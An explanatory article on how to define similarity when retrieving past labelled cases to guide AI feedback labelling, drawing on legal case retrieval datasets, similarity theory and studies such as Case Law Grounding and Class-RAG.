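# How to define case similarity when retrieving past decisions for feedback labelling

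## Why similarity has to be defined before past decisions can guide a label

Feedback labelling means judging what an AI model produces so that the judgments can be used to train or evaluate a model. A labeller reads a user's request and a model's response, then records a feedback label, which says whether the response is acceptable, violates a rule, or is better than another response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people supply the labels and developers use them to adjust the model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model does much of the judging by picking the candidate output that best fits a list of written principles. In both methods, a principle is a written rule or value statement that the labels should apply.

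Two labellers applying the same principle can still disagree. One remedy, borrowed from law, is to keep decided cases and show the labeller a few that resemble the new item, so that like cases get like labels. A case here means an item together with the circumstances that matter for judging it, and a precedent is a decided case that the labeller treats as a reason to decide a new item the same way. How the team defines "resemble" determines which past cases the labeller sees, and so can affect the label.

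### Why principles leave room

Labellers might be given this invented principle: *do not help a user act against standing professional advice without pointing them back to the professional*. It is usually easy to apply, but it leaves unclear whether a prescription amounts to standing advice against stopping the drug, whether a stock closing line about seeing a doctor counts as pointing the user back, and whether general information is a form of help. Careful labellers can answer these questions differently without misreading the text.

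Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), argues that any rule in ordinary language has this problem, and draws on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to explain why. For Hart, a rule has a core of settled meaning and a fringe of cases that its wording does not settle. People who write rules do not know which situations will arise, and they have not fully worked out what they would want in them. Rules of interpretation can shrink the fringe but cannot remove it, because they also use general words.

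Model labellers have the same gap and fill it less visibly. Caputo recounts an experiment in which Sandipan Kundu and colleagues trained a model on a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model did surprisingly well, detecting harmful content better than a model trained on human feedback. But Kundu and colleagues cautioned that the model supplies its own meaning for "good for humanity", presumably from its training data, and they found that more specific principles gave them better control. The finding about specific principles seems more important for labelling, because a labeller whose verdicts are good on average can still apply a principle to borderline cases in ways its drafters never intended.

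### What decided cases add

Caputo compares the labeller's position with that of a judge. A judge with a new dispute starts from the statute, turns to earlier cases that applied it, and extends the pattern she finds in them to the new facts. Later judges can then draw on her reasons. Caputo proposes that AI developers likewise supplement their written principles with human decisions on varied cases that illustrate them. A model given only the word "fairness" has to rely on whatever it already associates with the word. If it is also given a set of fair decisions, it can draw on examples of how the word is applied, much as a lawyer who knows what a statute's words mean reads the case law to see how courts have used them.

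The argument is conceptual, and Caputo calls for experiments to test it. Researchers have already proposed two approaches along these lines. Case law grounding gives precedents to human and model decision-makers, and case repositories are built around dimensions that experts name. The legal comparison is limited because precedent in common-law systems constrains judges, sometimes requiring them to follow decisions they disagree with, whereas a past label has only as much authority as the labelling instructions give it.

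Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tried using cases in training. They started from deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason through detailed safety rules before it answers. They worried that a rule such as "refuse all cyberattack generation" would make the model refuse to help an instructor whose students are meant to attack a simple website hosted for the class. So they wrote a prompt with short rules and a few illustrative cases for the relevant hazard category, had the model produce its reasoning and answer, and applied reinforcement learning to the results. The model scored −1 for complying with a harmful request, 0 for refusing without reasoning, and 1 for refusing with reasoning.

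The study used only 500 harmful requests. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 44.4 to 20.4 per cent, while the share of safe requests that the model answered rose from 88.0 to 89.1 per cent. On a second small model, Deepthought-8B, the same attack's success rate fell only from 84.0 to 76.2 per cent.

A side experiment by Jin and colleagues is closer to labelling because the cases were in the prompt, with no extra training. It compared a long rulebook with short rules plus cases, and the short rules plus cases did better on all three models tested. But attacks on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct succeeded more often with either prompt than with none (78.3 per cent of the time with the rulebook, 72.2 with the cases and 44.4 without instructions). The two prompts also differed in both the length of the rules and the presence of cases, so the shorter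 rules may explain the improvement. The team doesn't describe ranking cases by similarity to the request. In training, they matched cases by hazard category, which is itself a coarse definition of similarity. The study gives some support to the idea that cases can help a model apply a principle, but it doesn't establish which cases a labeller should see.

### From stored case to new label

A labelling system that uses precedents has five steps, whatever software runs them.

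1. **Store.** The team keeps its decided cases in a repository. An entry needs the request, the response and the label, and is far more useful with the reasons and the version of the principle that applied at the time.
2. **Retrieve.** For each new item, software gives the stored cases a similarity score and ranks them.
3. **Select.** The system keeps the top few, perhaps after removing duplicates or decisions that the team has since overruled. The number that remains is the retrieval window, *k*.
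4. **Decide.** The labeller, a person or a model, reads the new item, the principle and the *k* precedents, and assigns a label.
5. **Write back.** The team adds the newly labelled item to the repository, where it can serve as a precedent in turn.

Let *x* be the new item, *R* the repository and *s*(*x*, *c*) the similarity score between *x* and a stored case *c*. In the simplest version, the labeller sees the *k* cases in *R* with the highest *s*(*x*, *c*). If *R* holds 10,000 cases and *k* is 5, the score determines which 9,995 decisions play no direct part in the label. If one of those is a better precedent, the labeller has little chance of noticing, because it is not shown.

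With write-back, the similarity score also affects later labels. A bad precedent can produce a wrong label, which can then be retrieved as a precedent itself. This is one way hidden drift can occur, where labellers' treatment of the same kind of item changes over time although the principles haven't changed, and routine checks don't detect it.

### An invented example

Suppose the principle about professional advice is in effect and a new item, N, arrives. In N, the user wants to stop taking a prescribed antidepressant, and the response gives a schedule for coming off it without mentioning the prescriber. The repository holds four past cases, which are invented, as N is.

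| Item | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | The user asks about side effects of the same antidepressant, and the response describes them | Acceptable |
| B | The same as N, but with a heart drug | Violation |
| C | The user wants to remove a wall against an engineer's warning; the response explains how and does not mention the engineer | Violation |
| D | Nearly the same wording as N, but the prescriber has agreed to the plan and the response refers the user back to them | Acceptable |

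The correct label for N is "violation" because the user is acting against a current prescription, and the response helps them do so without referring them back to the prescriber.

B and C support that label. D's text looks most like N's, but D supports the opposite label. D differs from N in two deciding features, the prescriber's agreement and the referral back. A deciding feature is a fact that would change the correct label if it changed, and either of these would be enough to make N acceptable. D is therefore a misleading analogy for N, meaning a retrieved case that resembles the new item but differs from it in a deciding feature.

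### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) that a question like "Which of the four is most similar to N?" has no answer until someone says in what respect. If sharing one property were enough, everything would be similar to everything, and if sharing every property were required, nothing would be similar to anything else.

Goodman showed that counting shared properties can't establish which past case is most similar to N. His argument treats a property as a class of things, so that having the property means belonging to the class. Among *n* things, any two belong together to exactly 2^(*n*−2) classes, because each of the other things may be in or out. N and its four past cases make five things, so A, B, C and D are tied, each sharing eight classes with N.

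Most of those classes are arbitrary groupings, so similarity could be judged on important properties alone. Goodman accepted that this was more to the point, but he called importance "a highly volatile matter". At an airport check-in, a bystander may sort luggage by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about destination and ownership. In another of his examples, two glasses hold clear liquid and a third holds red. The clear ones look alike, but one is water and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red is water with a drop of dye. Goodman is thirsty, so the two glasses of water are the ones that are alike in the way that matters to him. D is like the acid because it looks like a match but differs in the property that matters.

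Psychologists have since shown that similarity can have an exact measure. Amos Tversky's contrast model of 1977 scores two things *a* and *b*, with feature sets *A* and *B*, as

*s*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* \ *B*) − β*f*(*B* \ *A*).

The first term raises the similarity score for shared features, and the other two lower it for features that only one of the pair has. The function *f* reflects how much each set of features matters, and θ, α and β weight the three terms. This addresses the complaint that similarity is hopelessly vague, but someone still has to provide the features and weights before the score can be calculated.

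A toy calculation shows how the weights given to features can change which past decision is retrieved. Suppose N is described by four features: the antidepressant, a schedule for stopping a drug, a user acting against advice, and a response that omits the professional. If each shared feature counts for one point, B scores three, C and D score two, and A scores one. If the antidepressant counts for three points instead, D rises to four and ranks first, ahead of A and B with three and C with two. If only the top-ranked case is retrieved, the labeller would see a violation under the first set of weights and an acceptable response under the second, even though the principle and the past decisions are unchanged.

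Every retrieval score depends on a choice about which features make cases similar, even if nobody wrote those features down. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with related content are close together. What counts as related depends on how the developers trained the embedding model. Issue tags are labels from a fixed list that identify the question a case raises. They make the choice explicit but allow only the distinctions on the list. Facets are named aspects on which to compare cases, such as who is at risk or whether the user gave consent, and somebody has to choose them.

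Goodman added that once we state the respect in which two cases are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. "These cases are similar in that both users act against advice" means only that both users act against advice. A labeller can check that statement against the two cases, which they can't do with a bare similarity score of 0.87.

It does not settle which respects to use. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a defender of reasoning by analogy, conceded that analogy needs criteria of relevance from outside itself. In a phrase Caputo quotes, it depends on "an apparatus that it is unable to produce". For feedback labels, the obvious source of these criteria is the principle. The one above mentions professional advice and pointing the user back, but not antidepressants, which is enough to prefer B to A. This is circular, since the team wanted precedents because the principle was unclear. Caputo's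 view is that principles and cases have to fill in each other's gaps. The example suggests that the clear part of the principle can pick out respects for comparison, and decisions made under it can then show how to read the unclear part.

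## What legal case retrieval counts as a similar case

Researchers build search tools for lawyers that take a new case, called the query, and rank earlier cases by how useful they should be in deciding it. To score a tool, researchers need an answer key that lists the right cases for each query. Whoever compiles the key must choose a definition of similarity, and the best-known keys use different definitions.

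### Cited by the court

COLIEE, the Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment, is a yearly contest whose first task uses judgments of the Federal Court of Canada. The organisers remove a judgment's references to earlier cases and ask contestants to find those cases in a collection. A case counts as relevant if the court cited it. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026), one team's account of its entry, describes the targets more narrowly, as the cases cited in support of the decision. According to *ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1* (2026), the 2026 collection held 9,556 documents, with a marker wherever the organisers had removed a citation.

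This definition is realistic and requires little extra labelling, since judges chose the citations in the course of their work. But a citation doesn't reveal why the judge chose the case. *Thomson* (2026), which uses the COLIEE task to test language models, lists five considerations: similar legal principles, related subject matter, comparable facts, consistent reasoning and precedential value. Precedential value isn't a kind of similarity, because a court may cite a case mainly for its authority. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes an entry whose ranking model takes into account how often courts have cited each case, because frequently cited cases tend to attract more citations. That helps to predict citations, but in a labelling system it would favour frequently cited cases over more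 suitable ones.

A missing citation is also weak evidence that two cases differ. The judge may not have known about the earlier case, or may have needed only one of several that made the same point.

In CLERC, a dataset of US federal cases, a past case counts as similar if it should support a single step in an argument. According to *DALDALL* (2026), the query is a passage of legal analysis, and the system must find the precedents that should support it. This is closer to the task of a labeller who understands most of a principle but is stuck on one phrase.

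### The Chinese court's official test

Chinese judgments don't cite earlier cases in this way, so Chinese researchers needed another definition. The Supreme People's Court provided an official one in July 2020, in guidance that requires judges to search for similar cases in certain circumstances. Under Article 1, a similar case resembles the pending case in its basic facts, points in dispute or legal questions.

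The two English accounts of Article 1 list its three grounds for similarity differently. The Library of Congress, in *China* (2020), joins them with "or". Supreme People's Court Monitor, in *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), gives an open list ending in "etc." and prints the Chinese text, which doesn't specify how many grounds a case must meet. If one is enough, precedents with opposite outcomes can both count as similar. In the invented example about stopping an antidepressant, case D shares most of N's basic facts, and case C, about the wall, shares N's legal question. Both would count as similar to N, but D is labelled "acceptable" and C "violation".

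Besides defining similarity, the guidance requires that a past decision already be in legal effect. Judges must search for similar cases when the relevant principle is unclear or courts have not yet agreed on one, when someone proposes sending the case to a judges' meeting or adjudication committee, or when a senior judge requires it. They start with the Supreme People's Court's "guiding cases", then move to its other decisions, those of the provincial high courts, and finally those of the next higher court and their own. They may stop at the first level that yields a match. Except for guiding cases, they give preference to decisions from the past three years. A judge should refer to a similar guiding case unless it conflicts with later law, but may follow or disregard other similar cases.

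A labelling team could borrow much of this by excluding overruled labels, ranking decisions that a panel has reviewed above those of a single labeller, and preferring labels given under the current version of the principle. These rules concern a precedent's authority, and they work best as filters or as a separate ranking step. If the team includes them in the similarity score, a labeller can't tell whether a case ranks high because it resembles the new item or because it has more authority.

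### Critical factors and the three aspects of LeCaRDv2

LeCaRDv1, a Chinese dataset from 2021, has 107 criminal queries and 10,700 candidate cases. Its experts judged two cases similar if they shared critical factors, which are either key circumstances (the important events) or key elements (the legal concepts those events fall under). For example, driving an overloaded truck into a cyclist is a key circumstance, and causing a major accident by breaking traffic rules is a key element.

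Li, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *LeCaRDv2*, objected that this definition covered only the facts of the crime. Two cases with similar basic facts can still lead to different sentences, and some cases turn on whether the police or the court followed proper procedure. They therefore asked experts to score three aspects separately, each from 1 to 4. The aspects correspond to three of the five reasons for searching that Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An Intent Taxonomy of Legal Case Retrieval*, identified from user surveys and search queries. (The other two are looking for a particular case and satisfying general curiosity.)

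| Aspect | What the expert compares | Score 2: only this matches | Score 3: only this matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization | What crime, if any, the facts amount to | Key circumstances | Key elements |
| Penalty | What bears on the sentence | The offender's circumstances, such as age, record and conduct afterwards | How the offender committed the crime, including means and harm |
| Procedure | Disputes about the legality of the proceedings | Procedural facts | Procedural issues |

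A score of 1 means neither part matches, 4 means both do, and 0 means the aspect doesn't arise. The experts also gave an overall score on a four-level scale from "irrelevant" to "highly relevant". Li and colleagues set no formula for deriving it from the other three scores and let the expert decide how to weigh them.

The characterization scale ranks a match in legal elements above a match in circumstances, which is the order a labelling team would want. Suppose a violation has two elements: the user acts against standing professional advice, and the response fails to refer them back to the professional. Compared with N, case B (the heart drug) scores 4, C scores 3, and D scores only 2, even though its wording is almost identical to N's.

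Before scoring, the LeCaRDv2 experts had to decide whether the query case constituted a crime and, if so, which one. They could recognise matching elements because they had already done much of the legal analysis. A labelling team that copies this definition needs a way to identify the likely elements of a new item before anyone has labelled it.

### Building and testing LeCaRDv2

Li and colleagues chose 800 queries from more than 4.3 million Chinese criminal judgments. Of these, 600 were ordinary cases, twelve for each of the 50 most frequent charges. To vary the difficulty, the team included cases whose charge a model predicted correctly and cases where it was wrong, with both high and low confidence. Another 100 came from appeals and retrials, where experts find it harder to agree, and the last 100 involved procedural disputes.

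Three search methods (shared words, text embeddings and shared law articles) picked 100 candidates for each query from a collection of 55,192, because comparing every query with every candidate would have meant about 44 million comparisons. Ranking systems from an earlier contest then cut the 100 to 30, and three experts judged each of the resulting 24,000 pairs.

The 41 experts all specialised in criminal law and had passed the national legal qualification exam. They trained for several hours and did practice tasks, which the author of the criteria corrected. The platform showed candidate cases in random order, so that a case's rank couldn't influence its score, and required experts to highlight the passages they based their judgments on.

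Even so, they often disagreed. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.5190 for overall relevance. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of judgments on which annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the experts would agree by chance 40 per cent of the time, a kappa of 0.519 would mean that they actually agreed about 71 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues take this kappa as a sign of high quality, though a common rule of thumb calls anything between 0.41 and 0.60 moderate.

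The final relevance score is the average of the three experts' scores, which can hide disagreement. If two experts give a case 4 and the third gives it 1, the average is 3, a score none of them chose. A labelling team that wants to know whether its definition of similarity is clear should keep the separate scores.

Li and colleagues then tested how well standard search methods found the relevant cases. They measured recall, the share of a query's relevant cases that appear among the first 100 or 1,000 results. BM25, a long-established formula, scores cases by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The other methods selected here from their results use embeddings. They first tested each method on all 800 queries without training. They then trained the embedding models on 640 queries and tested them on the other 160, but BM25 has no comparable training step.

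| Method | Recall in first 100, before training (%) | Recall in first 100, after training (%) | Recall in first 1,000, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6 | 60.5 | 70.2 |
| Chinese-RoBERTa, a general language model | 37.5 | 41.4 | 80.0 |
| BERT_xs, trained on criminal judgments | 4.5 | 20.7 | 49.4 |
| RetroMAE, designed for retrieval | 31.9 | 42.1 | 81.7 |

After training, the better embedding models found more relevant cases than BM25 in the first 1,000 results but fewer in the first 100. A labeller will see perhaps five cases, so the top-100 result is more informative, though 100 is still far more than a system would normally retrieve. BERT_xs did worst even though it was pretrained on several million criminal judgments, so exposure to legal text did not guarantee a useful similarity score.

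BM25's lead may partly reflect how the candidates were chosen, because BM25 was one of the three methods that picked cases for the experts to judge. Finding a good precedent that no expert saw doesn't improve a method's score. The candidates also came from an embedding model and from law articles, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. A team testing a labelling repository would have the same problem if it asked people to judge only the cases that its current system retrieves.

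### Topical relevance, legal relevance and what lawyers agree on

*Understanding Relevance Judgments in Legal Case Retrieval* (Shao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a searcher can judge a case relevant when it is not legally relevant. In its example, the defendant in the query case used a stolen credit card. Under the Chinese rules, a theft case is the more relevant precedent, though a search by topic might rank credit card fraud cases first.

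Wiggers (2023), in *The relevance of impact*, describes several kinds of relevance in legal search that Marc van Opijnen and Cristiana Santos had distinguished. Algorithmic relevance is the match between the words of the query and those of the document. Topical relevance concerns what the document is about, so a search for "trust" returns documents on the legal arrangement and none on confidence in other people. Situational relevance is usefulness for the user's task. Domain relevance is a document's importance within the law regardless of the task, such as the greater authority of a supreme court judgment.

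Wiggers tested domain relevance by showing 43 legal professionals eleven pairs of search results and asking which result in each pair should rank higher, and why. Their reasons included recency, legal hierarchy, authority and depth. Practitioners, scholars and information specialists did not differ significantly in the factors they gave. But participants saw only titles and summaries, for two queries, and had no case to decide. The study supports the idea that lawyers share some sense of which documents carry weight, but does not show that they would agree on which precedent fits a particular dispute.

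Situational relevance is closer to what a labeller needs. Wiggers set it aside because a legal search engine usually has no information about its user's task, but in labelling the task is always to apply a given principle to a given item.

Shao, Wu and colleagues tested people's judgments of case relevance more directly. Their 72 participants were specialists in criminal law, people trained in other areas of law, and people with no legal training. They judged whether candidate cases were relevant to a query, highlighted the text they relied on and gave reasons. The two legally trained groups were about equally accurate, but those from outside criminal law disagreed with one another more. Participants without legal training made more mistakes but agreed with one another more than some of the professionals did, because they often made the same mistakes.

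Agreement among labellers on which precedents are similar can't show that the team has the right definition, because they may all be relying on the same surface feature. The team also needs correct answers from people who understand the principle, or tests with pairs like N and D, where a small difference changes the label.

Written criteria helped only partly. Participants across the groups reported giving more weight to key elements than to key circumstances, as their instructions implied, but they understood "application of law" in different ways despite a clear definition. The researchers concluded that it was too general to use in practice. The Supreme People's Court's test includes the same ground, so a labelling team that adopts "raises the same issue under the principle" should spell out the possible issues.

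The passages that the study's search models focused on were closer to those highlighted by people without legal training than to those highlighted by lawyers. The models were basic by current standards, so the finding may not hold for newer ones.

Training a similarity score on expert judgments does not remove disagreement among the experts. *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (2025) reports on lawyers who searched documents for relevant material before a business deal. Models trained on individual lawyers' judgments agreed with each other about as much as the lawyers did. The task was different from comparing cases, but the result suggests that a score trained on one person's choices will reproduce that person's habits and add its own mistakes.

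### Keeping outcomes out of the score

A LeCaRDv2 query contains the facts of a case but not the court's reasoning or decision, while the candidate documents contain all three. This reflects how judges and lawyers search for precedents before a new case has been decided. If the query included the decision, software could do well in the test by matching the charge, law article or sentence, but a pending case has no decision to match. COLIEE's organisers remove citations from queries for a similar reason, because the citations would reveal the answers.

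Even for the penalty aspect, experts compare the circumstances that affect sentencing, such as the harm done and the offender's record, rather than the sentences themselves.

In feedback labelling, an outcome can leak into the score if a model first guesses a label and the system then uses that guess to find precedents. Let *ŷ* be the provisional label for the new item *x*, and *y*_c the recorded label of a past case *c*. A score with leakage might be

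*s′*(*x*, *c*) = *s*(*x*, *c*) + λ · [*y*_c = *ŷ*],

where the bracket equals 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't, and λ is the size of the bonus. In the earlier toy calculation, with equal weights for each feature, B scored three, C and D two, and A one. Suppose the model wrongly guesses that N is acceptable, and λ is 2. D rises to four and A to three, while B stays at three and C at two. D, the misleading analogy, now ranks first, and the labeller sees a precedent that seems to confirm the guess. Had the model guessed "violation", B and C would have led with five and four.

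Either way, the precedent adds no independent evidence, because the system chose it partly for agreeing with the guess. The leak also makes the retrieval look better than it is. If the team measures how often retrieved cases share the new item's label, a larger λ will tend to raise that rate whenever the first guess becomes the final label.

Removing the label field may not keep the outcome out of the similarity score. Stored reasons often contain phrases such as "the response was unsafe because", and an embedding of the whole entry will reflect them. A court's account of the facts can also hint at the outcome, since judges write it knowing what they decided and may stress the facts that mattered. A safer design computes similarity from the request, the response and any facts recorded before the decision, then shows the labeller the past label and reasons after ranking. The score should still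 include the features that decided the case. In case D, for example, the team can record that the prescriber agreed without recording that D was acceptable.

### What carries over to feedback labels

COLIEE's definition is the hardest to transfer because labelled items have no citation record. A team could ask labellers to note which precedents they relied on, but labellers could choose only from the cases they saw, so the record would omit any relevant precedent the retrieval system had missed. LeCaRDv2's approach transfers more easily because it needs only written criteria and people qualified to apply them. Characterization corresponds to whether and how a principle applies, and penalty corresponds to how serious a violation is, if the labels record severity. Procedure has no obvious counterpart for most items.

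The recall figures transfer less well. COLIEE documents typically run from 4,000 to 60,000 words, while many labelled items are a short request and a response. Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury explain in *Domain-specific Information Retrieval* (2026) that case retrieval is difficult partly because the query is a long document, much of it irrelevant to the search. Short items reduce that problem but often leave out facts. A court establishes the facts before it writes its judgment, but a labeller may have only the user's message, which might not mention whether a prescriber agreed to the plan. Past labels also rarely come with written reasons, so it can be hard to tell which feature decided them.

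Verberne and colleagues describe legal case retrieval as a task in which lawyers want to find all the relevant cases, or nearly all. A labeller, by contrast, has time to read only a handful, so the first few results and the mix of cases among them matter more.

Lawyers' searches suggest that the mix should include some contrast. *Diverse legal case search* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2023) examined a week of logs from a commercial search engine, including 281 sessions about criminal cases. Users searched for more than one charge in 46 per cent of these sessions and opened cases with different sets of charges in 84 per cent. The reasons for opening a case can't be determined from clicks, but Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to a need to compare and contrast. For N, that would mean showing D alongside B. D could lead a labeller to the wrong answer if shown alone, but comparing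 it with B draws attention to the two deciding features.

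## Ranking cases by text embeddings

Embedding retrieval is the easiest of the three methods to set up because nobody has to tag or describe the stored cases first. However, it ranks cases by whatever notion of similarity the embedding model learned in training, which is often meant for general-purpose use.

### From text to a ranked list

The team runs every stored case through the embedding model once and saves the resulting vectors (a vector is an ordered list of numbers). Current models produce vectors with several hundred to several thousand entries. When a new item arrives, the same model produces its vector, and software compares it with each stored one, usually by cosine similarity:

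cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*_d*v*_d) / (‖*u*‖ · ‖*v*‖)

*d* is the number of entries in each vector, and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Because the formula divides by the lengths, only the vectors' directions affect the cosine. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

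The software then sorts the stored cases by score and keeps the first *k*. Suppose an embedding model gives the four past cases these invented scores against N, in which the response helps a user come off an antidepressant without mentioning the prescriber:

| Rank | Case | Cosine with N | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D: nearly the same wording, but the prescriber agreed and the response refers back to them | 0.93 | Acceptable |
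| 2 | A: side effects of the same antidepressant | 0.86 | Acceptable |
| 3 | B: the same as N, but with a heart drug | 0.78 | Violation |
| 4 | C: removing a wall against an engineer's warning | 0.41 | Violation |

At *k* = 2 the labeller sees D and A. Both are labelled "acceptable", but the correct label for N is "violation". With a larger window, a majority vote gives "acceptable" by two to one at *k* = 3 and a tie at *k* = 4. A minimum score wouldn't remove D, because D has the highest score.

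The ranking also depends on which text goes into the model. D has two deciding features: the prescriber's agreement, which is in the request, and the referral back, which is in the response. If the team embeds requests alone, the referral can't affect the score. If it embeds each request with its response, a long response may largely determine the vector.

### Case law grounding

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) retrieved precedents by embedding distance and tested those precedents with both people and a language model. They used embedding distance because online communities lack the indexes that let lawyers search for cases by details such as jurisdiction and circumstances.

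The study had two tasks and five groups of participants. In the first task, 35 Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments from r/Coronavirus, r/Games or r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. In the second, 60 crowd workers rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. One group of workers had seen toxic posts but never been targeted, and the other had also been targeted. The correct answer for a Reddit comment was the moderators' actual decision, and for a post it was the relevant group's average rating, rounded.

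Chen and Zhang's system embedded each new item with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model and retrieved the 15 past cases with the highest cosine similarity. The decision-maker then marked each case as a precedent if its circumstances were similar enough to support the same decision, or as not applying if it differed in some critical respect. The most common label among the chosen precedents became the final decision. Chen and Zhang call these precedents binding because the decision-maker picks the precedents but not the outcome.

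A comparison group used only written rules, which were the community's published guidelines or, for toxicity, a list adapted from the original annotation instructions. GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, also did both versions of each task. The table shows the gain in accuracy from using precedents instead of rules, in percentage points, with the *p*-value in brackets.

| Group | People | GPT-4-turbo |
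|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: seen, never targeted | 16.7 (0.010) | 23.6 (0.004) |
| Toxicity: seen and targeted | 19.1 (0.019) | 20.8 (0.006) |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 (0.045) | 23.9 (0.011) |
| r/Games | 16.0 (0.029) | 32.9 (0.006) |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (0.721) | 10.6 (0.229) |

Precedents helped significantly in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 for the model. Chen and Zhang suspect that they didn't help significantly in r/AmItheAsshole because its moderators were lenient even about doubtful comments, which left less ambiguity to resolve.

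Two reference lines accompany these results. The oracle line counts an item as correct whenever at least one retrieved case has the right label. It often fell short of 100 per cent in small windows, so for some items no choice among the retrieved precedents could have given the right answer. The same thing happens to N at *k* = 2. In larger windows the oracle reached 100 per cent more consistently, but this is easy with only two possible labels, because one "keep" and one "remove" are enough even if neither case resembles the new item in any way that matters.

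The nearest-neighbour line shows the results of treating every retrieved case as a precedent and taking the majority label. The gap between this line and the main results shows what the selection step adds to the ranking. Chen and Zhang's main significance tests compare precedents with written rules, so it is less certain how much the selection step adds.

The researchers simulated smaller windows afterwards. Participants had chosen precedents from all 15 cases, and any choice that ranked too low for a window of 1, 3, 5 or 10 was discarded. Accuracy levelled off at about *k* = 3 for the workers who had never been targets and *k* = 5 for r/Coronavirus, but was still rising at *k* = 10 for r/Games. Neighbouring window sizes did not differ significantly, and the smallest windows gave erratic results. The simulation assumes that people would judge three cases the same way whether or not they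 could see the other twelve. They may not, since a contrast like the one between B and D makes deciding features easier to notice.

Participants also gave a final decision that could depart from the precedents they had chosen. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from written rules. In r/AmItheAsshole, where binding precedents had not helped, free decisions were 20.0 points more accurate than decisions made from rules (*p* = 0.020). The model was not tested on free decisions because Chen and Zhang could not fit all the precedents into one prompt.

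In feedback labelling, a labeller normally reads the precedents and then decides freely, an approach that brought no clear gain in most groups. A team could expect the larger gains only if it let the chosen precedents determine the label, but its labels would then depend even more on what the search retrieves.

### How far the gains carry over

Chen and Zhang used the same embedding model throughout because they did not aim to compare models. Their results therefore show that precedents retrieved by embeddings can beat written rules, but not that embeddings define similarity better than tags or facets. Chen and Zhang also compared cases alone with rules alone, whereas a feedback labeller would have both.

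The measure of success somewhat favours precedents, because the same moderators and raters produced both the past decisions and the correct answers. A majority of past decisions can therefore reproduce a group's habits even where the published rules don't mention them. This is the right test for a team that wants new labels to match old ones, but it can't show whether the labels follow the principle more closely.

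The moderation samples were small, with three batches of ten comments for r/AmItheAsshole, two for r/Games and one for r/Coronavirus. On a batch of ten, one changed answer moves a participant's accuracy by ten percentage points. A strict correction for ten significance tests would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and only one of the eight significant gains would pass. But all ten differences favour precedents, which makes the overall direction more believable than any single figure.

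The voting rule can return the label of a misleading case even after the decision-maker has rejected that case. If two labels tie, the rule adopts the label of the closest case. If the decision-maker rejects every retrieved case, the rule treats them all as tied with no votes, so it again adopts the closest case's label. For example, if a labeller works on N with *k* = 2 and correctly rejects both D and A, the system still returns "acceptable" because D is closest. A labelling system should treat an empty selection as a sign that it has no suitable precedent, and send the item to someone who can decide it from the principle.

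The model's instructions for choosing precedents were also loose. They defined a past decision as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities to the past comment", a test that D passes easily. They also included the past decision, so its outcome could influence the model's judgment of relevance. A team could instead ask whether any difference between the two cases would change the label, and reveal the past label only after the model answers.

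### Retrieving from both sides

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system from Meta researchers, used embeddings differently to detect unsafe prompts, such as requests to an image generator. For each new prompt, it retrieved the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. A version of Llama-3-8B trained to use such examples then classified the prompt. The library held 7,050 examples (3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe), each with a short explanation from a larger model. To avoid near-duplicates, the team grouped similar prompts and kept one from the centre of each group.

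With two cases from each side, the labeller of N would see D and A but also B and C. The method uses the labels of past cases without guessing the label of the new one, so no provisional label affects the ranking. Its drawback is that the equal split can make a dissimilar case look like a serious competing precedent. If every close precedent is labelled "violation", the labeller still sees two labelled "acceptable", however little they resemble the new item.

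Chen and colleagues scored the system from 0 to 1 on how well it separated unsafe prompts from safe ones. On ordinary test prompts from the same source as the training data, the model scored 1.000 with or without retrieval. When the team added versions with typos, merged words and other disguises, its average score was 0.938 with retrieval and 0.908 without.

Retrieval made far more difference on I2P++, a dataset unlike the training data. With the original library the system scored only 0.229 on undisguised prompts. Adding 1,691 examples from I2P++ and another outside dataset raised the score to 0.791, with no retraining. Averaged over ordinary and disguised prompts, the score rose with the size of the added library:

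| Outside examples added | Average score on I2P++ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

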